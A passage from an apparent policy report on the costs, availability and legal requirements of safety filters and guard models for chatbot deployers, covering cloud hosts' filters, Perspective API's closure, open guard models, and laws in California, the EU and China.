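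The stricter rule can cause trouble for deployers whose ordinary work involves sensitive subjects. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, describes a Scottish start-up that had already set Microsoft's filter to its loosest level. The filter still blocked a prompt in which Bell's team found nothing high-risk, and blocked it again after they removed anything that might be misread. Bell reports that when the start-up applied for looser filters, Microsoft refused, giving the reason "Unmanaged", and said it couldn't accept applications for managed status.

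Outsiders can't tell from this single user's account whether the block was a mistake, but the refusal matches Microsoft's published rule. The start-up could move to a catalogue model and disable the filter there, so a strict default may push a deployer that needs slightly looser screening towards a model with none.

### Google's project-wide minimum

Google's Model Armor has "floor settings" that let a customer set a minimum level of screening for a whole project. Once an administrator has set the floor, Model Armor screens calls to Gemini models in that project even if the developer has added no safety checks to the application. A company with 20 chatbots in one project can set up screening once instead of 20 times.

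According to Google Cloud, the command that connects the floor setting to Gemini puts it in a mode that inspects text without blocking anything. The administrator has to run a second command to start blocking, and has to turn on logging to see what Model Armor found. Someone who ran only the first command could believe the project was protected when Model Armor was not blocking any harmful exchanges.

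A developer can also attach a template, a set of Model Armor rules, to a single request. The template takes precedence over the floor, so the company has to control which templates its developers use. If the request instead turns on Gemini's own safety filters, both those filters and the floor apply, and the stricter result takes effect.

Google Cloud says "only baseline model behaviors are active" if a customer sets up neither Model Armor nor Gemini's adjustable filters. Google's few permanent filters still run, but otherwise the application depends on the model's trained refusals. Model Armor's floor settings are useful to an administrator who knows about them, but they aren't a bundled check, because the customer has to switch them on and pay for the screening by the token.

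### Benefits and drawbacks of bundling

Microsoft's arrangement covers deployers who have never thought about safety checks, and spreads the fixed cost across all of them. Microsoft does not publish how many customers keep the default, but experience with encryption and two-factor login suggests that most small customers do.

The main drawback is that one threshold has to suit very different applications. The furniture shop can probably use Microsoft's medium setting without noticing any problem. A service that handles reports of violence or abuse would see far more mistaken blocks, and each might delay a real case. If the filter blocked 1 per cent of 10,000 case notes a month and each block cost $5 of staff time, the blocks would cost the service $500 a month, even though the filter itself is free.

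An attacker who finds a way past a shared filter can use the same method on every application that relies on it. If the applications used different checks, some of those attempts would fail.

Lock-in is a smaller drawback. The deployer's thresholds and lists of banned words are tied to its account with the host, so it has to rebuild them if it switches hosts. A deployer that uses models from several hosts ends up with a different filter on each.

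Bundling can also make it harder to sell better checks. In the earlier invented example, one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and costs the deployer $2. A deployer with no other check would pay a vendor up to $0.00006 per exchange for a check that catches 80 per cent of harmful exchanges. Suppose the host then includes a free filter that catches 60 per cent and makes equally many mistakes. The vendor's check now catches only 20 percentage points more than the free filter, which is worth 0.2 × 0.0001 × $2, or $0.00004, so the most the vendor can charge falls by a third.

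The effect is stronger if the deployer can't switch the host's filter off. Adding another check then means running both, and the second brings its own false positives. Even if it caught 80 per cent of what the first one missed, it would save the deployer only $0.000064 per exchange, less than the $0.0001 those false positives would cost in lost sales, so the deployer would turn it down even if it were free. Society would gain $0.00166 from the second check, about three times its cost at AWS's price.

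This calculation doesn't prove that bundling has reduced competition. Security companies paid hundreds of millions of dollars for guardrail start-ups when Microsoft already had a default filter, so they evidently expected customers to pay for more than that filter offered. Many of the products they bought also cover prompt injection and agents, where Microsoft leaves much of its protection off by default.

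### The rise and closure of Perspective API

A free service avoids some of these problems because it works with any model and the deployer can stop using it at any time. The longest-running large example is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to score how likely a comment was to drive people out of a discussion. Most of its users were websites screening comments written by people, but AI researchers adopted it too. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to remove toxic text from training data.

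Jigsaw (2021) reported that the free service handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* later reported almost two billion uses a day by over 1,000 partners in 18 languages, and credited the service with helping The New York Times triple the number of articles open to comments. Filtering two billion short comments a day at AWS's price for a content filter would cost $300,000 a day, or about $110 million a year. Jigsaw will have spent much less, but it hasn't published the figure.

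The price was one reason for this growth, though probably not the only one. Hartmann and colleagues also credit Google's reputation, simple scores, a fast response and a surge of concern about online abuse around 2017. Once enough researchers used Perspective, others chose it so they could compare results. The paper relies on a review of 241 publications and doesn't separate these causes.

Perspective API was free, but developers had to apply for access and work within a quota, which they could ask Jigsaw to raise. Its introductory guide warned that the API was "not a plug-and-play product" and would need a technical team.

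Jigsaw also retrained the model without letting users stay on an older version. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 per cent. A website that kept the same threshold could therefore have ended up with a much more lenient filter. The service read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention. It also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

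In January 2026, Jigsaw told users that it would close Perspective API. *Add Perspective API* (qixils, 2026) reproduces the email, which gives two reasons: demand for a standalone tool had fallen as AI improved, and Jigsaw wanted to work on other problems. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct migration support. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access and larger quotas in February, so growing websites have since had to manage with the quotas they already had.

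A year's notice is fairly generous for a free service. Large publishers can probably replace Perspective without much difficulty, but smaller sites seem to have fewer options. On the support site of Discourse, a maker of forum software, one forum operator wrote that Perspective was basically the only toxicity tool their community had. Other users recommended general language models, which can apply a forum's own rules and may well do the job better. But hosts usually charge for those models by the token, and somebody has to write and test the instructions.

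### OpenAI's free moderation endpoint

Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's moderation endpoint could create the same kind of dependence. It is free, OpenAI controls it, and developers who request the latest version can get a different model from one day to the next. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and tells developers they may have to readjust their thresholds.

As a partial remedy, developers can keep results consistent by requesting the September 2024 version of OpenAI's *omni-moderation* by name. This works only while OpenAI still serves that version. A developer on OpenAI's forum found that two older moderation models had stopped working, apparently without warning.

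OpenAI has a stronger commercial reason than Jigsaw to keep its service going, because it sells models to the developers who use it. It has also made the check easier to add by letting developers put one extra setting in a request to an OpenAI model and receive scores for both the prompt and the response, with no separate call. OpenAI notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a program that blocked every flagged response would sometimes block a safe and helpful one.

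The endpoint scores text in thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm, sexual content and advice on committing crimes, and images in six of them. It can't process audio. None covers prompt injection, personal data or unsupported claims, so the furniture shop would need other checks for its credit card numbers and refund promises.

OpenAI limits free use according to a customer's usage tier, which rises as the customer sends more requests and spends more on the company's services. The table shows the limits in May 2026. The last column shows how many 500-token exchanges fit within the token limit, with one call for the prompt and one for the response.

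| Tier | Calls a minute | Calls a day | Tokens a minute | Short exchanges a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 250 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 2 | 500 | No limit | 20,000 | 40 |
| 3 | 1,000 | No limit | 50,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 2,000 | No limit | 250,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 5,000 | No limit | 500,000 | 1,000 |

The token limit is what matters for chat. Even the lowest tier would cover the furniture shop, whose 10,000 monthly exchanges average fewer than one a minute. A 200,000-character contract is about 50,000 tokens, which exceeds the per-minute allowance on the three lowest tiers. A deployer with 100 million exchanges a month, or about 2,300 a minute, could screen at most 43 per cent of them on the highest tier, even if its traffic were constant.

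Some developers have reported having to pay to use OpenAI's free moderation endpoint. In the thread *Rate limits for omni-moderation based on tier?*, a developer who wanted only that endpoint paid OpenAI a total of $50 to reach Tier 2. This removed the daily limit, but the token limit still blocked many calls. In another thread, *Moderation API always returns 429*, a developer with no prepaid credit couldn't get even the word "hello" screened, and a reply explained that an account must buy credit before the endpoint will work. These are individual reports, and OpenAI may have handled other accounts differently.

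The first developer asked OpenAI to start charging for the endpoint. A supplier loses money on every extra call to a free service, so it has to limit use in some way other than price. A busy deployer willing to pay the $0.00005 per exchange that Google charges can't buy more capacity from OpenAI at that price. Charging for the check could therefore raise coverage among deployers of this size.

### Open guard models and ROOST

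A supplier can't shut down an open guard model once people have downloaded it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, ROOST, a non-profit that supports free safety software, promised in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that the model "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Perspective's users don't have this protection, because Jigsaw kept the models on its own computers.

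The table compares three current models. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* documents the newest, from the French AI company Mistral.

| Model | Released | Weights | Licence | What it screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 21 billion or 117 billion | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy | Text, against the deployer's own policy |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 12 billion | Meta's Llama 4 licence | Text and images, in fourteen categories |
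| Shieldstral 1.0 (Mistral) | August 2026 | 3 billion | Apache 2.0 | Text and images, in twelve languages |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. Meta uses its own licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Llama Guard 4 seems to be Meta's latest version, since *RePolicy*, a research paper from August 2026, still used it for comparison.

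The models differ in how much work they leave to the deployer. Llama Guard comes with a list of harms, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy. *AprielGuard* (2025) had to write one before testing it. A bank with a compliance department may prefer to write its own rules, but the furniture shop would have to write them from scratch.

The 21-billion-weight version of gpt-oss-safeguard uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time, according to Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, which makes it faster than its size suggests, but reasoning before each verdict slows it down. TechInformed reports that OpenAI warned that computing cost and delay can make it impractical to run the model on everything. OpenAI also warned that a classifier trained on many labelled examples can do better on some complex risks.

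A deployer can easily download the wrong guard model. Majhi and colleagues tested six free guard models without retraining them, and a small version of Llama Guard 3 caught essentially none of the jailbreaks. It was working as intended, because its list of harms has no category for attempts to override a model's instructions. PromptGuard, another Meta model, is designed to detect jailbreaks, but it flagged 95 per cent of harmless prompts in the main test. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a deployer would have to test them to find out.

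ROOST tries to make this choice easier. It launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding, and its founders include Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. Its collection of models includes gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and a guard model from the Canadian research institute Mila for conversations about suicide. ROOST also plans a common interface that would let deployers switch guard models without rewriting their programs.

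Some of these models exist because their developers needed them. Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built Shieldstral partly to moderate its own products. This is a good sign for quality, since the model's mistakes affect Mistral too, but it doesn't guarantee updates if Mistral later changes its approach. Users can keep a downloaded model indefinitely, but without updates it won't be trained on new attacks.

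ROOST's two main tools, Coop and Osprey, help staff review reported content and write rules against abuse. They suit a social platform better than a furniture shop's chatbot. ROOST reports that Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day for organisations such as the social network Bluesky. Coop currently needs several database systems, though ROOST plans to let it run on one. ROOST also says that some advanced features depend on continued funding, so it still partly faces the problem that ended Perspective.

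### When running a check yourself pays

An open guard model has no metered price, but it needs a computer that runs all month. If the computer costs H a month and a metered check costs c per exchange, the two cost the same at

n = H / c

exchanges a month. Majhi and colleagues use Amazon's prices from December 2025, which were $0.202 an hour for a small server and $1.006 an hour for one with a graphics processor. Over 730 hours, these come to about $147 and $734 a month, whatever the traffic.

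The table shows how many exchanges a month a deployer needs before its own server becomes cheaper than each metered service. The last column adds $500 a month for a day of a developer's time beyond whatever work the metered check would need.

| Metered service | Price per exchange | Small server | GPU server | GPU server and labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $0.00045 | 330,000 | 1.6 million | 2.7 million |
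| Microsoft | $0.00114 | 130,000 | 640,000 | 1.1 million |
| Google | $0.00005 | 2.9 million | Never | Never |

These figures hold only if one machine can handle all the traffic. In the same researchers' tests, a check with 2 billion weights took 48.5 milliseconds per prompt. At two checks per exchange, one server could handle about 620 exchanges a minute. If traffic peaks at three times its average, that allows about 9 million exchanges a month, well above the break-even points for AWS and Microsoft.

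The GPU server costs more per exchange than Google's service at any volume. Even at 9 million exchanges a month, the server costs $0.00008 per exchange, and beyond that the deployer has to rent a second one. A skilled team could lower this cost by processing many texts at once. But the researchers timed the check on a more powerful processor than the one in the price, so the server's real capacity is probably lower. Larger guard models would also be slower. At two bytes per weight, Llama Guard 4 would fill all 24 gigabytes of this server's graphics memory, leaving none for processing prompts.

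The small server is cheaper, but it can only run simple classifiers at a reasonable speed, and those classifiers missed most unfamiliar attacks in the same study.

Free weights therefore help large deployers most. At 10,000 exchanges a month, the furniture shop would pay $734 for a GPU server instead of $4.50 for AWS's filter. The server would spend about 16 minutes a month checking messages and sit idle the rest of the time.

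Each shop would pay far less if another company ran the model for many of them. One server could handle about 900 shops of this size, at roughly 80 cents a month each. Several companies already host open guard models this way. AWS charges for gpt-oss-safeguard by the token, and Microsoft offers it in its catalogue. Cloudflare built its gateway's guardrails on Llama Guard 3, and customers could turn them on with a few clicks and pay by usage.

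Hosted open models bring back metered prices and quotas, but they reduce the risk of a repeat of Perspective's shutdown, because a deployer can take the same model, policy and thresholds to another host if the first raises its price or closes the service. A small deployer still has to know the service exists and switch it on. ROOST doesn't remove those steps, because it concentrates on tools that organisations run on their own computers.

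## Laws that require safety checks

A law can make a deployer run a safety check that it wouldn't use even if it were free. The main laws in force in California and the European Union cover particular harms or kinds of product rather than requiring a check on every chatbot, and they mostly let the company choose the method. China's rules are broader and more specific.

| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | Small firms | Penalty |
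|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A protocol against suicide and self-harm content | No exemption | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
| EU AI Act, bans added in 2026 | Mainly providers of AI systems | Safeguards against sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Lower maximum fine | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
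| China's generative AI rules | Companies offering AI services to the public | Screening of prompts and tests of responses | No exemption | Warnings, suspension, or penalties under other laws |
| EU Digital Services Act | Services that store or publish users' content | Ways to report illegal content and contest decisions | Exempt from many duties | Up to 6% of turnover |

### California's law on companion chatbots

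The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for customer service don't count, so the furniture shop has no duties under SB 243. The model's host and developer have none either, unless they also run a companion chatbot.

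SB 243 prohibits an operator from letting its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows are minors, the operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law doesn't require a separate safety check for any of this, so an operator could try to rely on the model's training. But the operator still has to recognise suicidal messages, and a classifier is an obvious way to do it.

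SB 243 has no rule for a check that stops working. If the software fails for ten minutes, an operator could argue that it still maintains a protocol, while an injured user could argue that the chatbot should not have engaged with anyone during that time. Until a court decides, the safer choice for an operator is to block the chatbot's replies while the check is down and show a prewritten message with a helpline number.

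People injured by a violation can sue, and the prospect of paying $1,000 could change a deployer's decision about buying a check. In the invented example from earlier, a harmful exchange cost the deployer only $2, too little to justify the check. If one in 200 missed harmful exchanges led to a $1,000 award, the average cost of a missed exchange would rise to $7, just enough to justify it. Legal fees would strengthen the incentive, while victims who never sue would weaken it.

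From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will provide some of the first public figures on what crisis protocols do. They won't show what share of exchanges was screened, because operators don't have to report how many they handled or screened.

### Other state laws and pending bills

Eleven American states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). All of these laws impose similar duties to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and most exempt customer-service tools, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

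Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. *The Rest of the West*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds both more demanding than California's. Washington's law covers eating disorders and bars "suggestive dialogue" with minors. Oregon's requires "additional intervention" when a user continues to express distress, but doesn't define the term. Individuals can sue under both laws. Oregon sets damages of $1,000 per violation (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026), while Washington relies on its general consumer protection law and sets no fixed sum.

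California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed more child-safety bills in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a summary of one chatbot bill, lists an annual risk assessment and an independent audit among the bill's requirements. GovBuddy still described SB 1119 as a bill on 15 September, so both requirements are best treated as proposals. The SAFE Bots Act, the GUARD Act and the CHAT Act, which FPF mentions, were also proposals in the US Congress in spring 2026.

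### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly than this report does. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the furniture shop commissions a chatbot built on a rented model and offers it under the shop's name, the shop is probably a provider. If it subscribes to another company's finished chatbot, it is a deployer.

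Most of the Act's detailed safety duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and an ordinary shop chatbot isn't one. The shop has to tell customers they are talking to a machine, but the Act doesn't require it to screen their messages.

The clearest duty to run something like a safety check comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. They cover systems built for that purpose, and systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards, including filters on prompts and outputs, refusal training and cleaning the training data.

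A company that merely uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make the forbidden material. A furniture shop can lawfully use another company's image generator to picture sofas in living rooms, even if the generator's provider neglected the safeguards. The EU therefore places the duty to add safeguards on the provider, which can build them into the product.

The regulation doesn't specifically cover outages, but it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the banned output and a way to correct misuse. A provider whose filter often failed and let requests through unchecked would have trouble defending it. For high-risk systems, the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

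Small firms get lower fines and less paperwork. The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two figures, and small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower. The regulation now also applies the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, but only for offences less serious than breaking a ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, suggests the change is broader than this.

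The maximum fine can differ tenfold between companies of similar size. Suppose two companies each have a turnover of €50 million, but one has 240 employees and the other has 260. The first, a medium-sized enterprise, faces a fine of up to €3.5 million for breaking a ban, while the second, a small mid-cap, faces up to €35 million. Authorities must consider a company's economic viability when they set a fine, so the actual difference may be much smaller.

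For high-risk systems, small firms and mid-caps can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. They still have to reach the same level of protection.

### China's screening rules

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. The measures do not exempt small firms. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and then retrain or adjust the model.

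A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 comes much closer to requiring safety checks directly. To comply, companies must screen users' prompts with keywords, classifiers or similar methods, and keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. The service as a whole must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a similar sample that it should answer. A national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but services able to influence public opinion need a security assessment, so companies have a strong reason to follow it.

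The 2024 document calls for backups and a recovery plan to keep the service running. This continuity rule doesn't specify whether an exchange should go ahead when only the safety check has failed.

Building keyword lists and test questions is a fixed cost, which makes buying them attractive. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and others sell text moderation to companies. Many Chinese websites bought moderation before chatbots existed, so the presence of these sellers doesn't show how much demand the AI rules created.

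### Exemptions in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs content that users post online, exempts small firms from many of the duties for online platforms, including those on internal complaints and on protecting minors. A firm is small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. It must still let people report illegal content. The exemption ends if the EU designates its platform as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

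Staff numbers are a poor measure of how much harm a chatbot could do. A companion app with ten employees could have two million users, and a similar exemption would free it from the most important duties. In eSafety's inquiry into four companion apps, the two with no dedicated safety staff had the largest gaps in their checks. An exemption based on the number of users or the kind of harm would fit the risk better. The AI Act also avoids the problem by simplifying the paperwork without lowering the level of protection, although small firms still have to pay for that protection.

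### A model of where to place the duty

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to ask whether a rule should bind the developer of a general-purpose model, the specialist that adapts it, or both. In the simplest version, a regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree how to share revenue. The developer brings the technology to a safety level β₀, and finally the specialist raises it to β₁. Their profits are

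developer: δ·r·β₁ − c₀·β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)·r·β₁ − c₁·(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Because costs rise with the square of the effort, sharing the work is cheaper than leaving it all to one company. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

The table applies these formulas with r, c₀ and c₁ all set to 1 and revenue split equally.

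| Minimum safety level | Developer's level, β₀ | Final level, β₁ | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 for the specialist | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.40 for the developer | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

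Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety. If the developer did nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer would lose revenue. But if the law requires the specialist to reach at least 0.40, the developer can do nothing and leave the specialist to reach that level alone. The developer loses a little revenue but saves the cost of its own safety work, so its profit rises while the product becomes less safe.

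Laufer and colleagues' own example uses a minimum of 0.49, which reduces safety only slightly, from 0.50. If the companies split the revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety under the formulas, by about a quarter in the worst case. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak minimum backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as both get some. A minimum at or above the level the companies would reach anyway can't backfire.

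In this example, a strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety but eliminates the specialist's profit. When the regulator sets suitable safety minimums for both companies, both earn more than they would without a rule. Each company would do more safety work if the other did the same, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so unless a rule makes it binding.

The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product even without a rule, which is doubtful when the harm falls on strangers. The developer must also be able to cut its safety work for the regulated market without hurting its reputation, and the specialist must be able to make up any shortfall. But the furniture shop can't retrain a model to refuse requests, and its own filter may miss what that training would have stopped. Laufer and colleagues tested the idea in simulations, not against the behaviour of real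 companies.

California's SB 243 binds the operator and not the model's developer, which could lead developers to relax their safety training. It probably hasn't done so, since developers sell the same models to thousands of other customers and many run their own chatbots. The risk seems greater for a filter that a host can easily switch off for one group of customers. A legislator could reduce that risk by placing a duty on the host too, or by setting minimum requirements for deployers above current practice.

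### Costs that favour large companies

Trade groups object that safety rules burden small firms more than large ones. ACT, which represents app developers, reports in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that its members considered the AI Act's high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Both groups represent companies that would have to pay, but fixed compliance costs do take up a larger share of a small firm's budget.

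Suppose a law requires an independent audit costing $20,000 a year, a hypothetical figure. The audit would add about 17 cents to each exchange for a deployer with 10,000 exchanges a month, but less than 0.002 cents for one with 100 million. The 17 cents is several hundred times the price of screening an exchange with AWS. An audit rule could therefore drive small companion apps out of the market even if the safety checks were free.

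Companies that already meet a standard may also welcome it for competitive reasons. The chief executive of Headspace, which runs a mental health chatbot, told reporters that SB 243 might "raise the bar on others", according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Stricter rules protect users if other companies' chatbots are unsafe. They also protect Headspace from cheaper competitors, so its support is weak evidence that the law is easy for everyone to follow.

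Requiring hosts to run safety checks would spread the fixed cost of those checks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to make cloud companies keep records, verify customers and enforce rules when people use AI models. It also cites work arguing that voluntary guidance and duties on developers should come before direct regulation of those who adapt the developers' models. Ansari rates 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use as relying on technology that large providers already sell or run. A second rater scored seven of the 20 and gave exactly the same rating as Ansari on five.

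Requiring hosts to run safety checks has limits as well. A host that must inspect every exchange learns a great deal about its customers' users, and Ansari warns that this raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training does. A deployer that runs an open model on its own servers also has no host to screen its traffic. A law could also require these deployers to run the checks themselves, but enforcing that would mean finding thousands of privately run servers.

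### Buying the cheapest product that complies

A mandate may lead deployers to buy whatever check meets the legal requirement. SB 243 requires a protocol but doesn't set a detection rate, so an operator could pair a short list of banned words with a helpline message and miss anyone who described suicidal thoughts in other words. The law does require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, which would make such a crude list hard to defend. But lawmakers replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters after this and other changes, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

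A performance standard addresses the problem by setting a result instead of a method. The EU's image bans do this loosely, counting safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. China's pass marks are more exact, but they can still mislead. A service that refuses 93 per cent of forbidden questions overall has about a one-in-ten chance of scoring 95 per cent or more on a random sample of 300. A larger sample would fix that, but the company also writes its own test bank, which gives it the same incentive to choose an easy test as a vendor benchmarking its own guardrail.

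Performance standards also have to cover the languages customers use. OpenAI's free check caught almost nothing in the Tamil test described earlier, so a deployer in Singapore could pass an English test and still leave its Tamil-speaking users unprotected.

### Guaranteed customers for vendors

Without a legal requirement, the deployer in the worked example would pay at most $0.00006 per exchange for a check. If it legally had to run checks to keep its chatbot open, it would pay up to the chatbot's whole profit. A vendor with few competitors could then raise its price a lot and would have less reason to improve its product, because customers could no longer go without checks.

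Competition should prevent most of this for ordinary text filters, because several large companies sell them and open alternatives exist. The danger is greater if a law names a certification that only a few vendors hold or requires audits from a short list of approved firms.

A free public guard model would limit prices further. A government could fund an open model, test it and declare that deployers who use it properly have met the basic duty. A Singapore government agency has already built a check for local languages, so a public body can do this. Small deployers would still need someone to host and connect the model. The government would have to keep paying for updates, because every deployer using the model would share its weaknesses. Deployers with riskier applications would need additional checks.

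### Blocking too much

A deployer has a reason to block more if it is penalized for missing harm but not for blocking by mistake. FPF expects some of the new state laws to have this effect. Washington's rule on eating disorders could lead operators to block ordinary questions about nutrition. An operator unsure what "suggestive dialogue" means will probably choose a strict filter.

California's governor gave a similar reason for vetoing another bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. The governor was concerned that this might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots (DLA Piper, 2025). Industry critics feared the loss of AI tutors and of tools that detect early signs of dyslexia, according to Newsday. Children's advocates disagreed, and one thought SB 243 gave only "minimal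 protections".

The size of the penalty affects which filter a deployer chooses. Of the three cloud platforms that Unit 42 tested, Platform 1 was the most lenient, and Platform 3 blocked far more harmless prompts than Platform 2 while stopping only slightly more attacks. With the invented figures for harm and lost sales, a deployer would switch from Platform 1 to Platform 2 once a missed harmful exchange cost it about $13 on average, and to Platform 3 only at about $12,500. A moderate penalty could therefore improve protection without much over-blocking, while a small chance of a multimillion-dollar judgment might lead the deployer to choose Platform 3.

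A law can also limit mistaken blocks directly, as China's 5 per cent cap does. The cap is loose compared with the 0.1 per cent in the worked example, but the test uses questions about sensitive subjects, where mistakes are more likely. Chinese law also requires companies to suppress political speech that would be legal in California, and a cap on mistaken refusals does not limit refusals that the state wants.

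### Liability instead of detailed rules

Legislators could let deployers choose which safety checks to run and make them pay for the harm they cause. A deployer that knows its own traffic can then pay for checks only where they help. This approach also avoids writing today's technology into law.

Liability works badly when victims can't identify the deployer. Someone who loses money to a scam letter will rarely learn which chatbot polished it. Small companies may also be unable to pay. A company with $50,000 in assets and no insurance can lose only about $50,000, whether the court awards $100,000 or $5 million, so the threat of a larger award gives it no further reason to pay for safety checks. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that expects to pay claims has reason to ask what the deployer screens and how much traffic it checks.
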